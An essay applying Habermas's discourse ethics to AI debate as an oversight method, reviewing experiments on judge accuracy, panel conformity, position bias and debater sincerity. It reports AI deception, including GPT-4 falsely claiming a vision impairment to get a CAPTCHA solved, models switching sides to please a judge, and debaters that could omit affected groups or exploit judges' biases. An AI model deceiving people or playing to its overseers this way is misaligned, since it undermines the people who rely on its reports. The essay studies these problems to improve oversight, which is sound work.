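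Habermas makes a related complaint about the American political philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents or social position. Since nobody in this imagined situation knows anything that sets them apart, they all reason alike, and one person can work out the choice for everybody. Habermas objects that Rawls designs the norms of a just society "on the drafting table" and then measures real societies against them, which is a job for citizens. Rawls could answer that his design is a proposal and that citizens may reject it. That is a fair answer from the author of a book, who has no power over his readers, but it is less convincing from a hospital that has already adopted a rule and justifies it by the verdict of a debate.

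### The judge as a solitary reasoner

The judge of an AI debate is better placed than the director. The debaters raise points she would have missed and attack each other's arguments, whereas Kant's test involves no opponent. But after the debate, the judge, like the director, considers the rule from the position of people she has never met and decides whether it is acceptable. Only her answer counts, and no ventilator users are present to correct her if she is wrong about them.

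The two debaters may also contribute less than two points of view, because in self-play they are copies of one model. They can still find different arguments, since each gains by finding them, but if the model has little information about life on a ventilator, a second copy adds none. If the judge is an AI model too, the whole procedure can run without anyone whom the norm affects.

### People who can never attend

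The real discussion Habermas demands cannot include everyone the bed rule will affect. Some are not yet born, and even those now alive are far too many to bring together. Habermas therefore allows advocatory discourse, in which those present argue on behalf of affected people who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the actual discussion could shrink to two people, while those affected could include everyone, born or unborn, to whom anybody owes moral consideration. Two people who imagine the views of millions are doing almost what Kant's solitary reasoner did. The encyclopedia concludes that Habermas can then no longer claim that dialogue gives better moral knowledge.

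Christopher McMahon objects that if judgment had to be joint, nobody would have a reason to judge first. This leads to a similar result, because it leaves only separate judgments that happen to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McMahon (2000), in *Discourse and morality*, also argued that joint judgment would make it impossible to break a valid norm. Suppose a surgeon ignores the bed rule and gives a bed to his cousin. He no longer joins in the agreement, so the norm is no longer valid, and nobody can tell him that he has done wrong. Habermas can answer this objection more easily than the first, because the surgeon's dissent would count only if he could defend it to the others with reasons, and "he is my cousin" is not a reason they could share.

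Together these arguments show that dialogue is not always better than thinking alone. Two managers discussing lung patients may know no more about them than one manager does. Dialogue helps more when more of the people described can correct the description. A manager who tells twenty lung patients that they mind waiting less than others do will be corrected within a minute, while one who only thinks it may go on believing it for years. This also limits when advocatory discourse can excuse leaving people out. Future patients need an advocate because they cannot attend, but a hospital that appoints one for patients in its own wards does so mostly to save itself trouble.

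### Debaters as advocates for the absent

AI debate suits this work partly because, under (U), the debater attacking the bed rule only has to find one group that could not accept it. The defending debater in effect claims that every group could accept the rule, and its opponent picks the group to test. A well-informed opponent would probably pick patients with dark skin, whose oxygen readings may be too high, or patients with chronic lung disease. A committee of healthy administrators might not have thought of either. The dispute then narrows from the whole population to the burden on one group, much as the debate about prime numbers narrows to a single number.

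The judge can check a single number, but she cannot work out for herself whether dark-skinned patients could accept the longer wait that a faulty reading gives them. The hospital can ask them, and this is the natural way to finish such a debate when the people concerned are alive and able to answer. The debaters will have helped by identifying whom to ask. Nobody can ask future patients, so the judge has to rely on what their advocate tells her.

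It therefore matters who authorizes the advocates and who can correct them. A patients' association can dismiss a spokesman who misrepresents its members. Patients have no such control over a debater, which gets its task from the developer or the hospital and its reward from the judge's decision. It will press a group's complaint only as long as this helps it win. If the lung patients' complaint seems most likely to win, it may never mention the ventilator users, even if they have just as much to complain about. The defending debater has an incentive to describe all the groups as content.

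An AI advocate may also describe people too generally. Seyla Benhabib criticised moral theories like Habermas's for losing sight of what she calls the concrete other, a particular person with particular needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Gordon Finlayson replies that people in a discourse exchange perspectives with actual individuals, and would gain nothing from exchanging them with others in general. This reply works for a meeting of patients and doctors, but less well for a debater that has never met a patient and describes a typical one, whom the judge could probably have imagined without help.

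A hospital could do a good deal about this by giving both debaters interviews with patients, letting patients' groups name points that the debaters must address, and sending those groups the transcript before the judge decides. A patient who reads that people like her would accept the rule could then write back that she does not. The hospital could also appoint someone independent to check what the debaters say about future patients, though that person would be guessing too.

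### Ten groups and one verdict

Suppose the debate has gone well and the rule has won. Suppose also that the verdict justifies a probability of 0.9 that any given group of affected people would accept the rule. This is generous, since the verdict only shows directly what one judge thought. If there are ten such groups, and whether one accepts has no bearing on whether another does, the probability that all ten accept is

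0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Each group is very likely to accept the rule, but at least one would probably reject it. For a 90% chance that all ten accept, each would need about a 99% chance of accepting. But on the original figures, the chance that more than half of the groups accept is already over 99%. A verdict that is an excellent guide to what most people would accept can therefore still be a poor guide to whether the norm satisfies (U).

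However, the groups are unlikely to be independent. If they would accept or reject the rule for the same reasons, their answers will tend to agree. If all ten always give the same answer, the chance that all accept is 0.9, the same as for one group. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the groups share a single answer and a 50% chance that they answer independently. The correlation between any two groups is then 0.5, and the chance that all accept is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.62.

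Opposed interests have the reverse effect. Beds are scarce, so a rule that moves one group up the queue moves another down. Suppose exactly one of the ten groups will reject the rule because it bears the whole burden, and the hospital has no idea which. Each group still has a 0.9 chance of accepting, but the chance that all ten accept is zero.

A figure of 0.9 for each group is thus compatible with anything from 0 to 0.9 for all of them together. To narrow that range, a reviewer has to know why the groups would agree. They might have heard one another's reasons and found them good, as Habermas hopes, or they might share a mistake, such as trusting the faulty oxygen readings.

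### Panels of judges

A hospital might appoint several judges instead of one to get better decisions. Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each topic. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, each in three turns of at most a hundred words.

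About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They might then read a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely paid for some research and lost interest. There, the debater defending the false statement argued that nobody can ban something that does not exist. Participants chose between the two statements before and after reading. The AI judges in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

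| Judges | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Three people, majority vote | Debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
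| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 corrected a wrong answer and only 4 gave up a right one. Consultancy mainly made people more confident, raising their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate result is encouraging, but people in the debate condition started well below chance, so they had more room to improve than those in the consultancy condition, and the two groups ended only nine points apart. Even after the debate, people who started with the false general belief were right 44% of the time, which is below chance.

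Majority votes by groups of three gave the best human results. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the voters never met. The improvement over single judges is about what one would expect from probability alone. If three people each have a 57.6% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 61% of the time. Voting helps only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and it lowers accuracy when each is more likely to be wrong.

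Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. The group members had little to tell each other, because they had all read the same short text about a subject that was new to them. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with Habermas, who expects people to judge better after hearing one another. A lung patient on a panel about hospital beds, by contrast, would know things that the other members do not.

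Among the AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 and badly hurt Gemma, a small open model. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also told some AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50% to 60% but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's.

AI judges tended to conform when they discussed their answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8% of the time. When the researchers required panels to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave in, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

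Minority judges often gave way when they were right. In the panels of three copies, those who had started from the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who had started from the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong views may have been more persuasive, or that the judges held more firmly to the false beliefs they had received. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for the judges' confidence, so the evidence for it is weak. The pattern reversed in panels that combined different models and gave them different personal backgrounds. In mixed panels of seven, the corresponding figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds at once, so it is unclear which made the difference.

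Although discourse aims at agreement, the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 show why a panel that must reach consensus can be further from Habermas's ideal than a panel that votes. People's agreement to a norm is evidence in its favour only if they could have refused, and a panel that can't finish until everyone agrees puts pressure on whoever is holding out.

All the questions in the experiments were factual, so the results are evidence of how judges and panels behave, but a panel's success on a question about nuclear fusion does not show that a norm the panel approves is valid.

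Some of the remedies do not carry over to norms either. Majority voting helps with facts because it cancels out individual mistakes. But if a panel votes two to one for the bed rule and the third member is a lung patient, her vote may be the objection the panel should look for under (U) rather than a mistake. Weighting votes by confidence is even more doubtful, since it would give a self-assured surgeon more say than a frightened patient.

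### What to ask about the choice of judges

A reviewer should first ask who chose the judges and what that person stood to gain. If the hospital's management wrote the bed rule and also picked the judge, a verdict for the rule deserves little weight, however good the debate was.

Next, the reviewer should ask whether any of the judges belong to the groups that the norm burdens. Under (U), a norm is valid only if people with these groups' interests could accept it, and a panel that excludes them all has to guess whether they could. Having an interest in the result is a reason to exclude someone from judging a factual question, such as how accurate an oximeter is, but not from judging a norm. A lung patient as the only judge would be no improvement, since she would have to guess about everyone else. A panel with members from each of the main groups has less to guess, although one member still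 cannot answer for all lung patients.

How the panel reached its decision also matters. The judges should write down their answers and reasons before they talk, so that a reviewer can see who changed sides and whether a new argument persuaded them. The hospital should publish the vote count along with the dissenters' reasons. If the judges are AI models, the reviewer should find out whether they are copies of one another, because seven copies of the same model may all miss the same problem and vote unanimously.

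## Rights to speak, to question and to set the options

A lung patient on the hospital's panel of judges may only be able to read a transcript and tick a box. Habermas's rules of discourse would also let her question assertions, introduce her own, and express her needs. In AI debate, the debaters have very equal rights to question and introduce assertions, but the judge can do much less. Whoever writes the question often chooses which norms are debated.

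### The debaters

Experimenters treat two debaters more equally than almost any meeting chair treats speakers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people and AI models judged debates about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater's statement could be up to 150 words long, and a lone consultant's up to 300, so that the judge read the same amount either way. The limits were strict partly because AI judges tend to favour whoever writes more.

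If the debaters take turns, the second can answer the first one's closing statement, but the first cannot reply. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, because a previous experiment had found that judges favour the second speaker. The order may not always matter. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared the two arrangements with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) and found no significant difference in accuracy.

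Timing can also reveal which debater is defending the wrong answer. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters were people, many from a university debating team. The debater defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither statement in a round until both were ready.

Judges may also favour a side because it appears first or second on the page. Khan and colleagues therefore had AI judges decide every debate twice, with the order swapped. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that swapping made no difference to average accuracy, and concluded that randomising the order is enough. That is sound advice for an experiment with thousands of debates, but the hospital has only one. Suppose a judge picks whichever side appears first in 20% of debates and decides the rest on their merits. With a random order, position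 alone will give the hospital the wrong winner 10% of the time, and the hospital will not be able to tell from the transcript. An AI judge that decides the debate in both orders will choose different winners when it is judging by position. People cannot read a debate afresh a second time, so a hospital with human judges would have to give each order to a different group.

These precautions bring AI debate closer to Habermas's ideal than its other features do, but they do little for the right to express needs. A debater can report that ventilator users fear losing their place in the queue, but it will never need a bed itself, so the hospital would be guaranteeing equal treatment to the two participants with the least at stake.

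### Judges who read and judges who ask

In some of Khan and colleagues' debates, a human judge could comment after each round, ask for clarification, or question either debater. These judges were no more accurate than judges who only read the finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, because judges can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Perhaps the opposing debater had already asked most of what the judge wanted to know.

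The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had more power. They could ask questions, tell a debater what it still had to prove, and end the debate when they chose, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. They were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. Judges could ask questions in consultancies too, so the difference probably came from having an opponent in debate. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes brought it out, but a judge who has not read the story has to guess at the questions that an opponent who has read it would know to ask.

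Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 argued. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, and the researchers thought this was because the model was not yet good at arguing or deceiving.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. A hospital manager who discusses the bed rule with a chatbot may ask as many questions as she likes, but nobody will point out any she has missed.

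A judge's power to end the debate can also take away a debater's right to answer. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing her mind. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations, which seems a sensible rule that would add little time.

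These results are from 2023 and 2024, and AI debaters have improved a great deal since. In a newer test from Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, human judges read a debate and then discussed it with two AI models, each defending one of the statements. Each judge and model had three turns of up to fifty words. The judges' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

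On this evidence, letting the judge speak adds little once she has two debaters. But the judges in all three studies were outsiders to the subject and had little to contribute except questions. A lung patient judging the bed rule may know that her own oxygen reading is 88% on an ordinary day, when she feels well. If she can only vote, she can use this knowledge herself, but the debaters can't respond to it and the other judges never hear it. For her, the right to introduce an assertion probably matters more than the right to ask a question.

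### Cross-examination between debaters

A right to question an assertion is worth little if the other side can ignore the question. In Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had failed to respond to its opponent in 21% of the debates that judges got wrong. Cross-examination can enforce the duty to justify an assertion on request.

Suppose the debater defending the bed rule says it protects "the sickest patients", using the phrase in one statement for the patients with the lowest readings and in the next for those most likely to die. The opponent can ask which meaning the defender intends. Either answer leaves part of the defence unsupported, because the patients with the lowest readings are not always the most likely to die. In one version of the procedure, the opponent asks a copy of the defender from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen the objection, so it cannot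 choose the more convenient meaning.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a stricter form, in which the two sides have different roles. They debate whether a long computation with random steps outputs "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. At each step, one debater states how likely the next bit of the computation is to be a 1, and the other, the cross-examiner, accepts or challenges that figure. If the cross-examiner accepts, the procedure draws the next bit and the debate continues. A challenge ends the debate, and the judge checks the disputed figure and awards the win to whoever was right. This lets a judge supervise a computation far too long for her to carry out.

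Habermas would give both debaters the right to speak and the right to question. In cross-examination, the questioner cannot make its own points, and a single false step decides the case. This suits a computation, in which one wrong step can ruin the result. But a debater who gets one survival rate slightly wrong may still be defending a good rule, and its opponent might have the best objection but be able to raise it only by disputing a figure. The case for cross-examination also seems to rest more on proofs than on experiments with judges. The looser form, in which both debaters can demand answers and make their own points, is better for moral questions.

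### What two fixed answers leave out

Suppose the hospital asks whether scarce beds should go to the patients with the lowest oxygen readings or to whoever arrives first. Patients with dark skin could not freely accept the first norm if the device reads too high for them. Patients who live far away could not accept the second, because someone less ill who lives nearby would get there first. But suppose everyone could accept a third norm. Doctors would measure oxygen in a blood sample, which avoids the device's error, compare it with each patient's usual level, and give the bed to the patient whose level has fallen furthest.

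The judge cannot choose this third norm. She may correctly decide that going by the lowest reading is better than going by order of arrival, but the winning norm would still fail Habermas's universalization principle (U). Either debater is free to mention the third norm, but neither has a reason to, because it is better than both norms they are defending.

The hospital could instead ask whether the lowest-reading rule is right. The side arguing "no" would then gain by describing the third norm. This is a better question, but if "no" won, the hospital would learn only that it should drop its rule. It would not know what to adopt instead, because the judge might have been persuaded by the blood test or by something else.

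A debate with two fixed answers also doesn't meet the 1983 version of (U), which requires comparing a rule with the known alternatives. The debate compares the hospital's rule with only one alternative, which the hospital chooses. A hospital that wants its rule to win could choose selling beds to the highest bidder as the alternative.

The question may also contain a false assumption. "Who should get the last bed?" assumes that only one bed is left, but the hospital across town may have six free. In 13% of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the question had a false presupposition or the official answer was plainly wrong. The researchers suggest that, outside experiments, debaters may need to ask the judge about her situation and values before they commit to an answer. They also warn that a debater could use this conversation to persuade her to frame the question in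 a way that goes against her interests.

Experimenters fix the answers partly because they need a real disagreement. Carro and colleagues instructed debaters to keep to a line of argument that fitted their side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. This avoids confusion in an experiment on nuclear fusion, but in a discussion of a norm it could prevent the two sides from finding out that they agree.

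Some designs are more flexible. In the open debates that Kenton and colleagues examined in 2024, one debater argued for the answer it would have given anyway, and the other had to take the opposite side. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI models start with different answers and look for the premise or step on which they disagree. On each turn, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But neither model could propose a third answer, and the researchers used only questions for which one of the two starting answers was right.

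In Irving and colleagues' original design, debaters choose their own answers, so one could propose the blood-test norm at the start, but neither could switch to it later without losing. The hospital could work around this limit by asking patients and staff for proposals before the debate, and by letting the judge reject both answers and explain why. A second debate could then test the norm that the judge or anyone else proposes instead.

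### Equal rights and unequal ability

Researchers on scalable oversight assume that debaters know more than the judge or reason better, since otherwise she would not need them. In discourse ethics, anyone who can speak and act may take part, but participants are supposed to answer one another and to agree only for reasons they have understood. A judge who cannot follow an argument still has the right to reject it, but she has no good way to decide whether she should.

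The gap in ability can be too wide for debate to help. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested four AI judges on questions where the judge and debaters had the same information. Only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with a debate, and the weakest judge did better alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in skill, though every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

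Political theorists have long made a related complaint about human discussions. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young argued that people included in a discussion may still not be taken seriously because they don't speak in the calm, orderly arguments that others expect. Lynn Sanders, in "Against Deliberation" (1997), cited research on American juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more and have more influence. Equal rights to speak can therefore favour those with the most practice at speaking. Young wanted storytelling and rhetoric to count alongside argument, and Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their lives in their own words.

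Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes how this happens in language. An ordinary speaker might ask how quickly cracks grow in glass, while an engineer writes "glass crack growth rate" and is taken more seriously. Sharoff also reports on a project in which 92% to 96% of the sentences in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as migrants and people with intellectual disabilities.

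A supporter of AI debate can reply that the judge does not need to be as skilled as the debaters, because each debater faces an equally skilled opponent. A clever, misleading argument that would fool the judge will not fool the other debater, who can explain to her what is wrong with it. Khan and colleagues found some evidence for this. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

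The reply deals well with the judge's weakness as a listener. But Young and Sanders worried mainly about people at a disadvantage as speakers, and a skilled opponent doesn't help a patient whose point neither debater has taken up. Suppose a ventilator user tells the hospital that she got through last winter by looking forward to her grandson's school play. A debater might turn this into "ventilator users report a satisfactory quality of life". The judge would then learn that she is satisfied, but not what she would lose.

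Sharoff is more hopeful about such translation and thinks language models could turn personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions listen to. This could help a patient whose letter would otherwise go unread. Young would probably object that the patient has had to adapt to an institution that still listens in only one way. The hospital can answer much of this objection by giving the judge the patient's own words alongside the debater's version.

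### Checks on a debate

A reviewer can test most of this without settling any philosophical dispute. The first three checks need little more than the transcript and some extra judges.

1. Present the same transcript with the debaters in the opposite order, to the same AI judge or to new human ones. Then rerun the debate with the sides exchanged. If the winning norm changes, the verdict is very weak evidence.
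2. List the objections that neither side answered, and find out whether the debater had no reply or had run out of turns. In the second case, allow one more round and see whether the judge changes her mind.
3. Ask the judge to put the losing side's best argument in her own words. If the losing debater's supporters would not recognise it, the argument was probably too hard for her, and an easier version should go to a new judge.
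4. Find out who wrote the question and the answers. Ask people from each affected group whether they would have proposed a different norm or a different question, and debate any serious proposal against the winner.
5. Let the judge put her remaining questions to both debaters and add what she knows from experience. A verdict that changes at this stage came too early.
6. Show a new judge the patients' statements in full, where the first judge saw only the debaters' summaries. If the two disagree, compare the statements with the summaries to see what the debaters left out.

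## Sincerity when positions are assigned

In most experiments, researchers assign the sides, so in a debate about the hospital's bed rule, one debater has to argue against the rule even if neither would call it wrong when asked. Habermas's rules allow participants in a discourse to assert only what they believe, so one debater may be breaking them from its first statement.

### How an assigned side breaks the rule

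If both debaters think the bed rule is right, the one assigned to attack it will assert something it does not believe. Swapping sides only moves the problem to the other debater. Because the two answers contradict each other, a view that both debaters share can fit at most one of them, and it may fit neither. For example, in a debate between going by the lowest reading and going by order of arrival, two debaters that both preferred the blood-test norm would both be insincere. Copies of one model tend to share their views, so in self-play at least one debater is usually insincere.

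The attacker may still say nothing false. It can correctly report that oximeters read too high on dark skin and that the rule favours some lung patients who are no sicker than they usually are. The only claim it doesn't believe is its conclusion that the hospital should drop the rule.

Habermas treats truthfulness as a duty of argument, not a moral duty. On this account, an insincere debater damages the procedure, whether or not it wrongs anyone, because deception can influence a decision that only reasons should determine. But a judge who knows that the hospital assigned the sides is not deceived about what the attacker believes, just as a lawyer's closing speech does not deceive a jury about what the lawyer believes. Telling the judge about the assignment therefore restores much of what the truthfulness rule protects, though it does not stop a debater from misreporting the evidence.

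### A claim that argument cannot settle

Habermas saw that speakers show sincerity through conduct and not through argument, because a hearer can also doubt the words "I really do mean it". The neighbour who asked for quiet because of the baby looks sincere if she keeps her own television low, and much less so if she starts drilling into the wall ten minutes later.

An AI debater's part ends with its last statement. It will never work on the ward or wait for a bed, so the judge sees very little conduct of this kind. But a developer can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times in different circumstances, which nobody can do with a neighbour.

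How sincere a debater sounds is poor evidence of whether it is sincere. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) used language models to simulate discussions based on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They compared the models' counter-arguments with successful human ones, looking for moves such as building trust or signalling similarity. They conclude that training on human preferences tunes models to mirror how people communicate, including these subtler moves. So a model can learn to write "I understand your perspective" because people respond well to it.

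### Can a language model mean what it says?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that a language model commits itself to anything when it produces a statement. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment in a practice where people track what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. Other people can challenge the speaker, withdraw her entitlement and make her bear the consequences. When a chatbot gives a patient wrong advice, people, not the chatbot, detect the error and answer for it. On this view the model makes no validity claims, because nobody can hold it to them.

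The argument's strength is that better models do not weaken it. Fenoglio accepts that some models can describe tendencies they acquired in training, and that some can detect, though unreliably, a concept researchers have inserted into their internal activity. A thermometer with a very accurate self-test would still not be answerable for the temperature it displays. The model lacks a position among people who hold one another to account, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

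One might object that an AI debate looks like such a practice, since the opponent challenges each statement and a debater that loses in training gets a lower reward. Fenoglio could reply that the judge and the developer decide what counts as a successful challenge, and that the debater owes nobody anything afterwards. This reply seems right about accountability, because someone harmed by the bed rule will complain to the hospital, and the hospital can't answer her by saying that the debater has lost its entitlement to speak.

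Other researchers are willing to say that a model believes an answer if it keeps giving it. The best argument for this is that we have little other evidence of what people believe. We say that a colleague believes in the bed rule if she defends it on Monday and again on Friday, in different words and to different listeners. Habermas's own test of sincerity is consistent conduct, and a model's answers are a kind of conduct. On this view, a model is insincere when the answer it gives the judge differs from the one it consistently gives elsewhere.

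*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a well-known case of something like this gap. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out robots. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. Prompted to write down its reasoning, the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The paper treats this as a limited analogue of an intention to deceive, because the model pursued a sub-goal that nobody had written into its instructions. Whether or not this counts as intent, the worker came away with a false belief that the model's written reasoning had described in advance.

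A third proposal does not rely on belief or intention. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, define functional strategic action as adapting the form of what is said to its expected reception, and make no claim about what, if anything, goes on in the speaker's mind. This allows Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action to apply to machines without a theory of machine minds. The danger a strategic speaker poses to an audience is that her words depend on who is listening, which anyone can observe from outside.

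Their evidence for it is thin. They ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious, each between four copies of GPT-5.2, and varied only what the copies were told about their audience. Variety of vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total, rose by 24.9% over a debate when the copies were told that university researchers were evaluating them. It rose by 20.6% when they were told nobody was watching, and by 17.7% when they were told the audience was not evaluating them. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant, so the results don't show whether being watched made a difference, which is the comparison that matters most. The copies also took similar philosophical positions throughout. A doctor who speaks more formally at a conference than in the canteen isn't lying. A model that changed its position to suit the judge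 would be better evidence.

A reviewer can start work without choosing between these views. If Fenoglio is right, the duty to be sincere falls on the hospital, which must mean what it says when it offers patients the verdict. The other two views lead to the same practical test of whether a debater's answers change with the listener.

### An experiment on moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They objected that earlier experiments had treated defending the wrong answer as lying. A liar must also believe that the answer is wrong, and a debater that sincerely believes a false answer may argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the truth.

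They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Fifty were disputed matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question five times in at most fifty words and were not allowed to stay neutral. The researchers took each model's most frequent answer as its belief and reworded the question. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

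Next they asked a model which side it would like to defend to convince the judge and win. They described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own answer. For instance, they would tell a model that ranked duty above retribution that the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. Only the debaters received this description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective. Each debater then had three turns of about 200 words and could not concede. For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies.

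When given a description of such a judge, all four models often abandoned their earlier answer for the side the judge seemed to favour. They rarely did so without the description. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would oppose them, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Changing position is much closer to strategic action than changing vocabulary is, but the models were following instructions. Many people told to win a debating game would also pick the judge's side, and nobody would take that as evidence of what they believe.

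All four models won more often when their assigned side matched their earlier answer, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against the debater's own view, and rated those against as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that this is because lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, as it does in people, but they doubt whether this explanation applies to AI.

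The judge's own leanings may be a simpler explanation. For each question, the researchers counted how often the judge chose the side it favoured overall, whichever models were arguing. The last column below shows the share expected from a judge who tossed a coin each time. It is above 50% because one side usually gets more than half of a small number of tosses.

| Format | Decisions per question | Average share for the favoured side | Share from coin tosses |
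|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, writing at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions. If so, those beliefs may also explain why debaters did better when they argued for what they believed. Many of the questions have fairly obvious answers, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certificates he does not have, and the judge probably agreed with the debaters on most of them. Suppose the judge shared a debater's view on 80% of the questions and ruled for the side it already favored 84.5% of the time. Debaters arguing for what they believed would then win about 71% of their debates (0.8 × 0.845 + 0.2 × 0.155), even if their belief had no effect on their arguments. The judge's prior beliefs would also explain how the better-rated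 arguments could lose. A cleaner test would have two equally skilled models, only one of which believed in the assigned side, defend that same side of the same question.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings. The second speaker's final statement is also the only part of the debate where the opponent can't correct a falsehood.

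The study's main limitation is that no person judged any of the debates. People bring stronger convictions to moral questions than the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they may notice insincerity that it misses or be swayed by charm that doesn't affect it. The researchers also call their measure of belief relatively weak. The judge was only somewhat less capable than the debaters, all the models are now old, and none had been trained for debate. Because the questions have no agreed answers, nobody can say whether the judge was right. If all four models held the same mistaken moral view, an advantage for sincere debaters would have made the judge more likely to favor that view.

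### Whether debate needs sincere speakers

A supporter of AI debate can accept all this and reply that it doesn't matter. The judge has to decide whether the bed rule is right, and an argument is no worse because the debater making it doesn't believe its conclusion. If the attacker exaggerates, the defender will point it out. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) takes a similar view of single statements. An assistant's report that it is raining in London is true if it is raining there. The paper stays neutral on whether such a system could have a mind.

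Concern with sincerity can even do harm. The political theorist Elizabeth Markovits (2006) argues that emphasizing sincerity in democratic debate makes it too easy to confuse being truthful with being right. A surgeon who defends the bed rule with obvious conviction may be wrong about every figure. Assigning sides at least discourages a judge from treating conviction as evidence.

The reply works well for reasons the judge can examine herself, but less well when she has to take a debater's word. If the attacker writes that it has read four hundred letters from ventilator users and that most of these users dread the rule, the judge cannot check this without the letters. The defender can if it has them, but a debater exposes a falsehood only when doing so helps it win, and some falsehoods help both sides. For example, both might claim that the hospital consulted its patients thoroughly, the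 defender because this makes the rule look fair and the attacker because it makes the patients' complaints look well documented.

Assigning sides can also hide agreement between the debaters. If two very capable models both think the bed rule is indefensible, the hospital would want to know, but the judge reads three rounds of disagreement and may conclude that the question is finely balanced. Neither model can correct this impression, because each has to argue its assigned side. The hospital can easily avoid the problem by asking both models for their views before the debate and publishing the answers with the verdict.

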